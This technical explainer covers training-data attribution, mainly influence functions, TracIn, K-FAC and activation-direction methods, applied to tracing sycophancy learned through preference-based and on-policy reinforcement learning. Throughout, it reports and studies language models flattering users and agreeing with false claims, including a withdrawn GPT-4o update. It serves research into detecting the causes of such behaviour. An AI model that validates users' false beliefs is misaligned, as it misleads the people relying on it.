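# Why influence functions struggle to attribute sycophancy learned through on-policy reinforcement learning

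## What influence functions compute and how reinforcement learning from feedback works

Training data attribution studies which training examples are responsible for a model's behavior. One of its main tools is the influence function, which estimates, without retraining the model, how much a quantity such as the probability of a particular answer would have changed if one example had been missing from the training data. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

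A sycophantic language model agrees with or validates what a user says when the facts or the situation call for correction or qualification. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), this failure is unusual because it often grows during preference-based training, the stage that developers add to make models behave better. Suppose an investigator has two versions of a model, saved before and after reinforcement learning, and the later version agrees with false claims more often. The investigator wants to know which training data caused the increase.

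OpenAI faced this question in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists as possible causes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment, an informed guess, was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not estimate how much each change contributed or trace the behavior to specific training examples.

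Some of a model's sycophancy probably predates reinforcement learning, so measuring what that training added requires a comparison with the earlier version. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open checkpoints of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every pretrained model already shifted its answers towards a claim placed in the prompt. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every later checkpoint, including those whose only further training was supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses).

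### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with preference pairs. A labeler reads a prompt $x$ and two responses and marks one as better. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response $y$ a numerical score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. In the standard recipe, as Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe it, the reward model is itself a language model with one extra layer that outputs the score. Training minimises a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

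$$\ell_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into the predicted probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$. The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and about 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher. If labelers pick the response that agrees with the user in enough pairs, scoring agreement itself higher becomes an easy way to reduce the loss.

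The policy, meaning the language model under training, then learns from the reward model in rounds. In each round the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores these responses (called rollouts), and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Training is on-policy when each round's rollouts come from the current or a very recent version of the policy. The aim is to maximise

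$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers $x$ with $y$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the base policy (the model before this stage of training). The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The parameters $\theta$ that training adjusts also determine which responses enter the average, which causes most of the difficulty with attribution.

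Two algorithms dominate this stage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) maximises, over the tokens of the rollouts,

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-c, 1+c)\,A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The version of the policy that generated the rollout is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so $\rho_t$ measures how much likelier the token has become since. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the rollout scored than expected, and the expectation comes from a second network, the value model. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The clip function confines $\rho_t$ to the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$, which removes the incentive to move far on the strength of one batch.

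Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It draws $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

with std the standard deviation. Say a prompt contains a false claim. Three of four rollouts correct it and earn a reward of 1, while the fourth agrees and earns 3. Each correction gets an advantage of −0.58 and the agreeing rollout gets +1.73. Had the agreeing rollout earned only 1.1, the advantages would have come out the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. So a faint lean towards agreement in the reward model can still produce a full-sized update. The calculation also shows that a rollout has no advantage apart from its siblings.

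Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from a language model judge. They picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophantic responses. After 1,000 steps, policies trained with a judge rubric that emphasised those values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than policies trained with one that suppressed them. The effect is modest and comes from one small model and hand-picked values. Still, the reward in that stage came from a rubric, so an investigator who searched human preference pairs would not have found the source of the effect.

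Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without both the reward model and the rollouts. It trains the policy on fixed preference pairs with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with a scaled log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. Its pairs stay fixed throughout training, so DPO is much closer than PPO or GRPO to the setting for which statisticians developed influence functions.

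### Deriving the influence function

Take any model with parameters $\theta$, training examples $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and a loss $L(z,\theta)$ for each example. Training finds the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss $J(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now reduce the weight of one example $z$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. At the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$ the gradient, the vector of slopes in each parameter, must be zero:

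$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} - \nabla L(z,\theta^\star)=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$$

where $H=\nabla^2 J(\theta^\star)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Let $f(\theta)$ be the target function, the quantity whose change the investigator wants to explain. Removing the example altogether corresponds to $\epsilon=1/N$, so by the chain rule

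$$f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta^\star)\;\approx\;\frac1N\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$$

with $\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after training without $z$. The right-hand side is the influence score. Its last factor, the example gradient, points in the direction in which the example's own loss rises, and without the example the parameters drift that way. The inverse Hessian turns this pull into a distance, which is large where the other data offer little resistance. The target gradient measures how much the movement matters for the behaviour in question. Koh and Liang define their score for adding weight to an example, so their formula carries a minus sign.

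A one-parameter regression illustrates the formula. Suppose a toy reward model predicts a rating of $\theta a$ for a response with degree of agreement $a$. We fit it by minimizing half the squared error on four rated responses, written as (agreement, rating): (1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 6). Least squares gives $\theta^\star = 18/10 = 1.8$. The first three ratings fit $\theta=1$ exactly, so the rating of 6 raises the estimate from 1 to 1.8.

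If the target function is $\theta$ itself, the target gradient is 1. The Hessian is the average of $a^2$, which is 2.5. For the response rated 6, the example gradient is $-2\times(6-3.6)=-4.8$. The estimated effect of removing it is $\frac14\times1\times\frac1{2.5}\times(-4.8)=-0.48$. Fitting the other three ratings gives $\theta=1$, so the actual change is −0.80.

| Removed response | Estimated change in θ | Real change in θ |
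|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), either one | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| (2, 2) | +0.32 | +0.53 |
| (2, 6) | −0.48 | −0.80 |
| (2, 2) and (2, 6) together | −0.16 (sum of scores) | −0.80 |

For single removals, the estimates have the right sign and order, but they underestimate the change by up to 40 per cent because the derivation treats the removal as infinitesimal, and here it takes away a quarter of the data. With 25 copies of the same four ratings, the estimate for removing one copy of the generous rating is −0.0192 and the real change is −0.0195. So the approximation for one example is very accurate in a large dataset with a well-behaved loss.

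### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a dataset that stays the same apart from the removed example, a single loss $J$ for training to minimise, parameters at the minimum of that loss, and an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang meet the last two requirements by assuming a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

Many different parameter settings of a neural network fit the data equally well, and the Hessian of the loss has no inverse along the flat directions between them. In a reward model, for example, adding a constant to every score leaves every Bradley-Terry difference unchanged, so if the last layer contains an additive constant, the loss is flat in that parameter. Developers also stop training before it converges, to save money or avoid overfitting, and away from a minimum the loss can curve downwards. The usual fix is damping,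 which adds a small number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, or of an approximation with no downward curvature, before inverting it.

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a small image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. With damping, the predicted and real changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. The test was an easy one, because they checked only the 100 most influential examples and retrained from the finished parameters instead of from scratch. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) concluded that the estimates often fail to predict the effects of retraining.

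Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explained why influence estimates disagree with retraining. They trained five kinds of network on images of handwritten digits, removed 20 random examples one at a time, and compared the estimates with the results of retraining from scratch. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, though correlations based on only 20 removals are noisy. The same estimates correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function, which starts from the finished model and raises the loss on the removed example while penalising any change in the model's other predictions and any large change in its parameters. Most of the disagreement with retraining came from the difference between this procedure and retraining, and little came from errors in the arithmetic. In a small Transformer language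 model, the largest source of disagreement was unfinished training.

An influence score for a neural network therefore estimates the effect of a small local edit to a finished model. That effect can differ greatly from the effect of training without the example, which the investigator wanted to know.

The scores can still be useful. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carry a given grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether the scores found those sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always carry the pattern or fact. They also cite a removal experiment from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) on sentences that bear on a grammatical rule without directly exhibiting it. Deleting the most influential of these sentences hurt accuracy more than deleting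 the same number at random. Both experiments involved pretraining on a fixed corpus.

### Cheaper relatives

A model with billions of parameters has a Hessian far too large to store, let alone invert. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Inverting these smaller matrices takes little compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a refined version called EK-FAC to score training sequences for models of up to 52 billion parameters. It computed the scores on pretrained models, even when the response to be explained came from a fine-tuned assistant. Anthropic's companion post, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), left fine-tuning,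 including reinforcement learning, for later work.

TracIn drops the Hessian. At several saved checkpoints, it takes the dot product of the example gradient and the target gradient, multiplies by the learning rate, and adds up the results. Because the method is simple, it is easy to adapt to reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses a score inspired by TracIn to discard rollouts with negative estimated influence before PPO updates the policy on the rest. TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a linear approximation built from compressed gradients, applies a standard formula for logistic regression, and averages the result over a handful of trained models.

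Trajectory methods give up on the idea of a minimum and follow the optimiser step by step. If example $z$ took part in the update at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, the estimated effect of leaving it out of that update is, up to a constant for the batch size,

$$\eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each factor in the product describes how one later update passes on or dampens the disturbance. SOURCE, the method of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), approximates such a calculation at lower cost.

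The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers almost always train language models with the AdamW optimiser. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared both formulas' predictions with the effects of actually removing data from single updates. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text at a moderate learning rate, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.83. For Llama 3.2-1B at the highest learning rate tested, it raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.28, so matching the optimiser helps but does not always make the predictions accurate. The tests replayed the recorded batches after each removal, which is possible in supervised training because what the model has learned does not alter the next batch.

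### Checking scores against removal

The direct way to check an influence score is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again and measuring the target function. In a large dataset, removing one example may change the model less than changing the random seed does, so researchers tend to remove many examples at once. Park and colleagues built this into a standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and train a model on each. For each subset, they add up its examples' influence scores to predict the target function. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured values. A score of 1 means that the predictions rank the subsets correctly, and 0 means that the predicted and measured rankings are unrelated.

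Adding up scores assumes that examples act independently, which can fail badly, as it does in the toy reward model. The scores for the two strongly agreeing responses sum to −0.16, yet removing both lowers $\theta$ by 0.80. Once the response with the generous rating of 6 is removed, the other ratings all fit $\theta=1$, so deleting the (2, 2) response as well makes no difference. Deleting the (2, 2) response alone would raise $\theta$ by 0.53, so no single score for it can describe both cases.

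Measuring the LDS also takes a lot of compute. The experiments with SOURCE used 100 subsets and trained several models on each. Randomness between seeds pulls the measured LDS towards zero, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows how to correct for it. In tests on an image classifier and two small language models, none involving reinforcement learning, the method reproduced the usual five-seed result with two to five times fewer training runs.

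### What changes when the policy writes its own data

Ordinary deep learning undermines the assumptions about the minimum and the Hessian, and on-policy training also undermines the assumption that the dataset and the loss are fixed. A rollout that changes the policy in one round changes what the policy writes in the next, so "removing a rollout" can mean either holding later rollouts fixed or letting them change with the altered policy. *RL-IF* (2026) tests both in separate experiments. Even a planted behaviour with a known cause is hard to trace under these conditions. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tried to trace one in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and found that much of the apparent signal came from confounds.

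The influence formula applies only to examples that appear in the training loss of the model under study. In PPO and GRPO, preference pairs never appear in the policy's loss, so the formula cannot directly measure their influence on the policy.

| Assumption | Ordinary deep learning | On-policy reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset stays fixed apart from the removed example | Holds | Fails: each version of the policy generates new rollouts, so removing one can change all later ones |
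| One fixed loss defines the goal of training | Holds | Fails for the loss that PPO and GRPO actually optimise: every round brings new rollouts, new advantages and a new $\pi_{\text{old}}$ |
| The parameters sit at a minimum | Usually fails, because training stops early | Fails, and the minimum of one round's loss is not the goal of the next |
| The Hessian has an inverse | Often fails; damping restores an inverse but changes the counterfactual | Often fails, and rollouts with negative advantages can add downward curvature |
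| The example appears in the model's own loss | Holds | Holds for rollouts; fails for preference pairs, which reach the policy only through the reward model |
| Effects of separate examples add up | Holds roughly for small removals | Less secure: in GRPO, removing a rollout and recomputing the advantages changes those of its siblings |

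## Turning agreement into a quantity that can be attributed

The investigator has observed that the final policy agrees with false claims more often than the base policy did. To use an influence function, the investigator has to express this as a target function $f(\theta)$, a single number that depends on the parameters and has a gradient. The target can simply measure the final policy, because the base policy's level of agreement doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning data, and subtracting it would leave the gradient unchanged. Choosing what to measure is harder, because different targets can rank the same training examples differently.

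### Candidate target functions

The simplest quantity to attribute is $\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, the log-probability of an agreeing reply $y^+$ that the investigator has written to a prompt $x$ containing a false claim. Computing its gradient takes one backward pass. But this log-probability is a sum over the reply's tokens, and most tokens in a long reply reflect grammar, topic and tone. A training example that makes the policy better at writing about vitamins will raise the probability of both a reply endorsing a bogus vitamin cure and a reply debunking it.

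A contrast with a correcting reply $y^-$ removes part of this problem:

$$f(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

Any words the two replies share at the start cancel exactly. After the first difference, shared words cancel only partially, so the replies should match in length, format and vocabulary and differ in their verdict. The investigator still invents both replies, and a target built in a context that never appears in real replies can even point in the wrong direction, as Nautiyal found.

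The third option is the rate of agreement among replies that the policy actually writes. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ agrees and 0 if it does not (a label, unlike the advantages $A_t$ and $A_i$). For one prompt,

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[A(x,y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)$$

The label attaches to the text and does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

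$$\nabla f = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In practice, the investigator samples replies, labels them, and averages their gradients, counting the gradient as zero for every reply that does not agree. A person or another language model can do the labeling, because no gradient has to pass through the labeler.

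The probabilities of all replies sum to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=0$. If the policy agrees with probability $p$, the gradient can therefore be rewritten as

$$\nabla f = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar g_{\text{agree}} - \bar g_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where $\bar g_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{other}}$ are the mean gradients of the log-probability over agreeing replies and over all others. So the agreement rate is also a contrast, with everything the policy might write in place of two hand-written strings.

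Estimating the gradient from sampled replies introduces variance. For example, if a policy with one parameter agrees with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)=0.1$, the true gradient of that probability is 0.09, but a single sampled reply gives an estimate of 0.9 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.27, three times the true gradient, and it takes 900 replies to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true gradient. Long replies increase the variance. Each token's gradient averages to zero given the tokens before it, so if the first sentence settles whether the reply agrees, the rest adds mostly noise. Subtracting a constant from $A$, much as GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can reduce the variance.

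The same toy policy shows that the three targets weight prompts very differently:

| Probability of agreeing | Gradient of log-probability of agreeing | Gradient of contrast | Gradient of agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 |

Averaged over many prompts, the log-probability target mostly reflects prompts on which the policy almost never agrees, while the agreement rate mostly reflects prompts on which it agrees about half the time. The agreement rate fits the complaint best, but it gives little weight to a prompt on which training has already pushed the policy to 99 per cent agreement, even though that may be the worst case. The contrast still gives weight to such a prompt.

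A fourth option is to use a direction in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading and writing text, as the target instead of the reply. How well this works depends on what the direction represents, so it is easier to judge once we know what the target should exclude.

### Why plain agreement is the wrong target

A model should agree with a user who says that the Earth orbits the Sun. If $A$ counts every agreement, training examples that taught the policy to confirm true statements will score as causes of sycophancy, and there may be many of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that human preference data often favoured validating responses most strongly where agreement was appropriate.

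Their alternative is to count only inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted what users said about the world, their preferences or themselves. Their grader, a language model with reference information about each claim, first sorts claims by validity:

| Validity label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
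| Partially valid | True in part, but missing an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Testable, but without solid evidence | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Evidence on both sides; experts disagree | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith or moral values | A statement of religious belief |
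| Unverifiable | A personal experience that outsiders cannot check | My boss yelled at me today |

Unverifiable claims get a second label, because a report of a bad day at work and a belief that strangers are plotting against the user call for different replies. The grader then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags any reply that fails to challenge a claim that warranted correction. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. A reply that mentions various theories and calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as implicit agreement, even though it contains no explicit "yes". A target based on the log-probability of "Yes, you're right" would miss this implicit agreement.

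The grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 275 of 299 prompt-response pairs. The annotators had discussed their conflicting cases before finalising their labels, so their majority label was close to a consensus. In all 24 errors, the grader flagged a reply that the majority had passed, and these errors make up about 15 per cent of the replies it flagged. On 99 held-out items with labels agreed by five experts, the grader matched 92.9 per cent of the labels.

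For attribution, the pattern of these errors matters more than their number. An error that affects all replies to a prompt equally drops out of the gradient, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=0$, but an error that depends on how the reply is written remains. If the grader tends to flag warm or hedged replies, the influence scores will partly attribute warmth or hedging. Hand-labelling a sample of the flagged replies before computing any scores would reveal this bias. The validity labels also need a reference to check claims against, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their framework does not extend to questions of advice, taste or values where none exists.

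### Averaging over many prompts

A single prompt is weak evidence of a general tendency, so an investigator would naturally average the target over many prompts. The influence score is linear in the target gradient, so a training example's score on the average target equals the average of its scores on the individual prompts. The investigator can therefore average the target gradients first and compare each training example with the result only once.

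Some invented numbers illustrate how many prompts this can take. Suppose a training example's score has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1 across independent prompts. With $M$ prompts, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{M}$, so the mean is two standard errors above zero only when $M$ reaches $(2/0.02)^2 = 10{,}000$. This is still a weak test when there are 100,000 training examples to score. If none had any effect and the noise were normal, about 2,300 would score at least two standard errors above zero by chance. Prompts written from one template are also not independent, so ten thousand of them carry less information than the formula assumes. And if thousands of training examples each contributed a little to the behaviour, their individual scores might not stand out.

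Large gradients cause a different problem. In a second invented example, one prompt has a target gradient of norm 50 and 99 others have norm 1. If the 99 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a norm of about 10, so the one prompt determines most of the result. Fifty of the others could match it if they all pointed in exactly the same direction. With a log-probability target, the outlier may well come from a long reply that the policy would almost never write.

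Scaling every gradient to length 1 prevents this but creates other distortions. When Sindlinger and colleagues used this scaling to look for the sources of facts, 22 per cent of the top-scoring sentences for their Wikipedia model were fragments without a finite verb, such as a city name followed by a date. They blame the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short sequence.

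Averaging can also hide real effects. A training example in which the model gives in to a user who claims to be a nurse might raise agreement with users who cite credentials and lower it with users who do not. The example's average score could be near zero over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, even though it changed the policy's behaviour in both groups. Scoring the groups separately would reveal this, but each score would be noisier because it would be based on fewer prompts.

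The averaging preserves whatever the prompts and replies have in common, which may be style. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, lettered options and JSON. They compared the gradients of supervised fine-tuning examples in eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Gradients from sets that shared an answer format but not a task had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after correction for noise. The similarity was about zero for sets with the same questions in different classes of format.

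They did not study conversational replies, so extending this to sycophancy is an inference. Still, if every agreeing reply in the target opens with praise and every correcting reply opens with "Actually", attributing the contrast may well turn up training examples with similar openings, regardless of what those examples teach about false claims. The obvious precaution is to vary the form of the replies independently of whether they agree or correct.

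Agreement between attribution methods does not rule out such artefacts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that use different information, such as gradients and word overlap, agreed little, and the level of agreement varied by task. Where they did agree, the agreement seemed to come partly from shared wording and artefacts of the prompts.

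### Testing whether high-scoring examples carry the property

We can test whether the scores follow the intended property only if we know that property's source in the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained models with and without the sentences that carry a given pattern or fact. For reflexive pronouns, removing those sentences lowered accuracy from 75 per cent to 50 per cent, which is chance. They kept only the test items that the model trained on the full corpus got right and the other model got wrong. They then ranked training sentences by influence contrast, which is the score on the correct test sentence minus the score on a nearly identical incorrect one.

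The table shows the percentage of the ten top-scoring sentences that had the property, for a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. GradSim compares gradients directly, TrackStar first corrects for directions common to many gradients, and K-FAC approximates the Hessian.

| Property | Correct example | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
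| Words that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which" phrases kept together | Which girls ran? | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |

K-FAC did best on all four, but its success ranged from 30 to 86 per cent. BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no gradients, found the reflexive pronouns every time. Many of the misses were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a test sentence about "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues ran everything on a single seed, so small gaps between methods mean little.

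The choice of target also mattered for reflexives and for words that need a negative context, where ranking by the correct sentence alone worked much worse than ranking by the contrast. For the other two patterns, the two rankings were fairly close.

Facts were harder to attribute, with at most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioning both entities in the fact, such as a city and its country. For the Wikipedia model, the best figure was 26 per cent, and with K-FAC about two-thirds of its top-scoring sentences mentioned only one of the two entities. Removing the supporting sentences had also lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so much of the models' accuracy on these facts seems to have come from elsewhere. Sycophancy is probably more like facts than reflexive pronouns, because the training examples that teach it can't be identified by a short list of words.

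### Using a direction in the model's activations

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the target reply with an internal representation of the trait. Let $h_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ on a test input $x$, and let $v$ be a direction associated with the trait, for example the average difference between activations on sycophantic and ordinary replies. The target function is

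$$f_v(\theta) = v^\top h_\ell(x;\theta)$$

and the rest of the influence formula stays as it was. The target no longer rewards a training example merely for making particular words likelier.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on two traits, sycophancy and "evil", in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used supervised fine-tuning to train both models on four datasets that mixed ordinary answers with bad ones: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. They then removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, trained again, and had a language model judge the trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four datasets. The methods that used a direction also did better in Llama. None of the experiments involved preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

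Their evidence about what loss-based scores pick up comes from the "evil" trait. For one test reply, which encouraged violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing, standard influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This is a single case, though the retraining results on the same fine-tuned model supported the same conclusion. The advantage was less clear on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, where a much simpler method did best overall. On that dataset, they tested only the "evil" trait in Qwen2-7B.

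That method, Vector Filter, just measures how far a training example's activations lie along $v$. A middle option, Projection Difference, subtracts the activations for the reply the model would have given anyway:

$$v^\top\big[h_\ell(x,y) - h_\ell(x,y')\big]$$

where $y$ is the training reply and $y'$ the model's own. Kowal and colleagues derive both as successive simplifications of Concept Influence. On 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the cost of the Hessian. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference beat Concept Influence on the opinion and medical datasets. They suggest that subtracting $y'$ helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so the difference singled out examples that would make it more so.

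All of these methods depend on $v$ representing sycophancy, but a direction can capture plain agreement just as easily as a written reply can. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed the average difference between disagreeing and agreeing activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added it to the model's activations during generation. Agreement fell by 89 per cent on topics where the model had endorsed two opposite opinions, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. But the model also became 14 per cent less likely to agree with well-established facts. Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied distinct regions of the activations, yet the direction projected equally onto both.

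A better direction would contrast inappropriate agreement with appropriate agreement, though whether this works may depend on the layer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement began to diverge around layer 10 and were nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a cosine of about 0.07. Sycophantic praise had a different direction from both at every layer, so a direction for agreeing with false claims would largely miss flattery.

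*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies the kind of projection that takes less compute to real post-training data. Preference data scored as more sycophantic than supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 3, but not for Tülu 3. Such a projection measures how strongly the model represents an example as sycophantic, which can differ from how much the example changed the model. Kowal and colleagues point out that an example can score highly simply because it resembles what the model already writes, in which case training on it would change little.

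## Scoring the preference data behind the reward model

The influence formula fits the reward model better than any other part of the pipeline, because the reward model is trained on a fixed set of preference pairs that all appear in its loss. The ordinary problems of deep learning remain, but removing one pair doesn't change the others, so an investigator can look for the pairs that led the reward model to score agreement too highly.

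### From a validation set to a score for each pair

Min and colleagues begin with a small validation set of pairs in which the labeler preferred the less sycophantic response. Their target function is the reward model's total preference loss on this set, which is high when the reward model ranks the more sycophantic responses first. To connect this with agreement, let $g$ be the reward of the more sycophantic response minus the reward of the other one. The loss on a validation pair is $-\log\sigma(-g)$, and its gradient is

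$$\nabla \ell_{\text{pref}} = \sigma(g)\,\nabla g$$

So the target tracks the difference in reward between the two responses, weighted by how wrong the reward model is. The weight is near 0 when the reward model scores the less sycophantic response much higher, and near 1 when it scores the more sycophantic response much higher.

Each training pair $d$ then receives the score

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{val}}(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top\, H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{\text{pref}}(d)$$

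where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the validation loss and $H$ the Hessian of the training loss. Like Koh and Liang's formula, this one estimates the effect of giving the pair more weight. A positive score therefore marks a suspect, a pair that pushes the reward model towards the sycophantic responses in the validation set.

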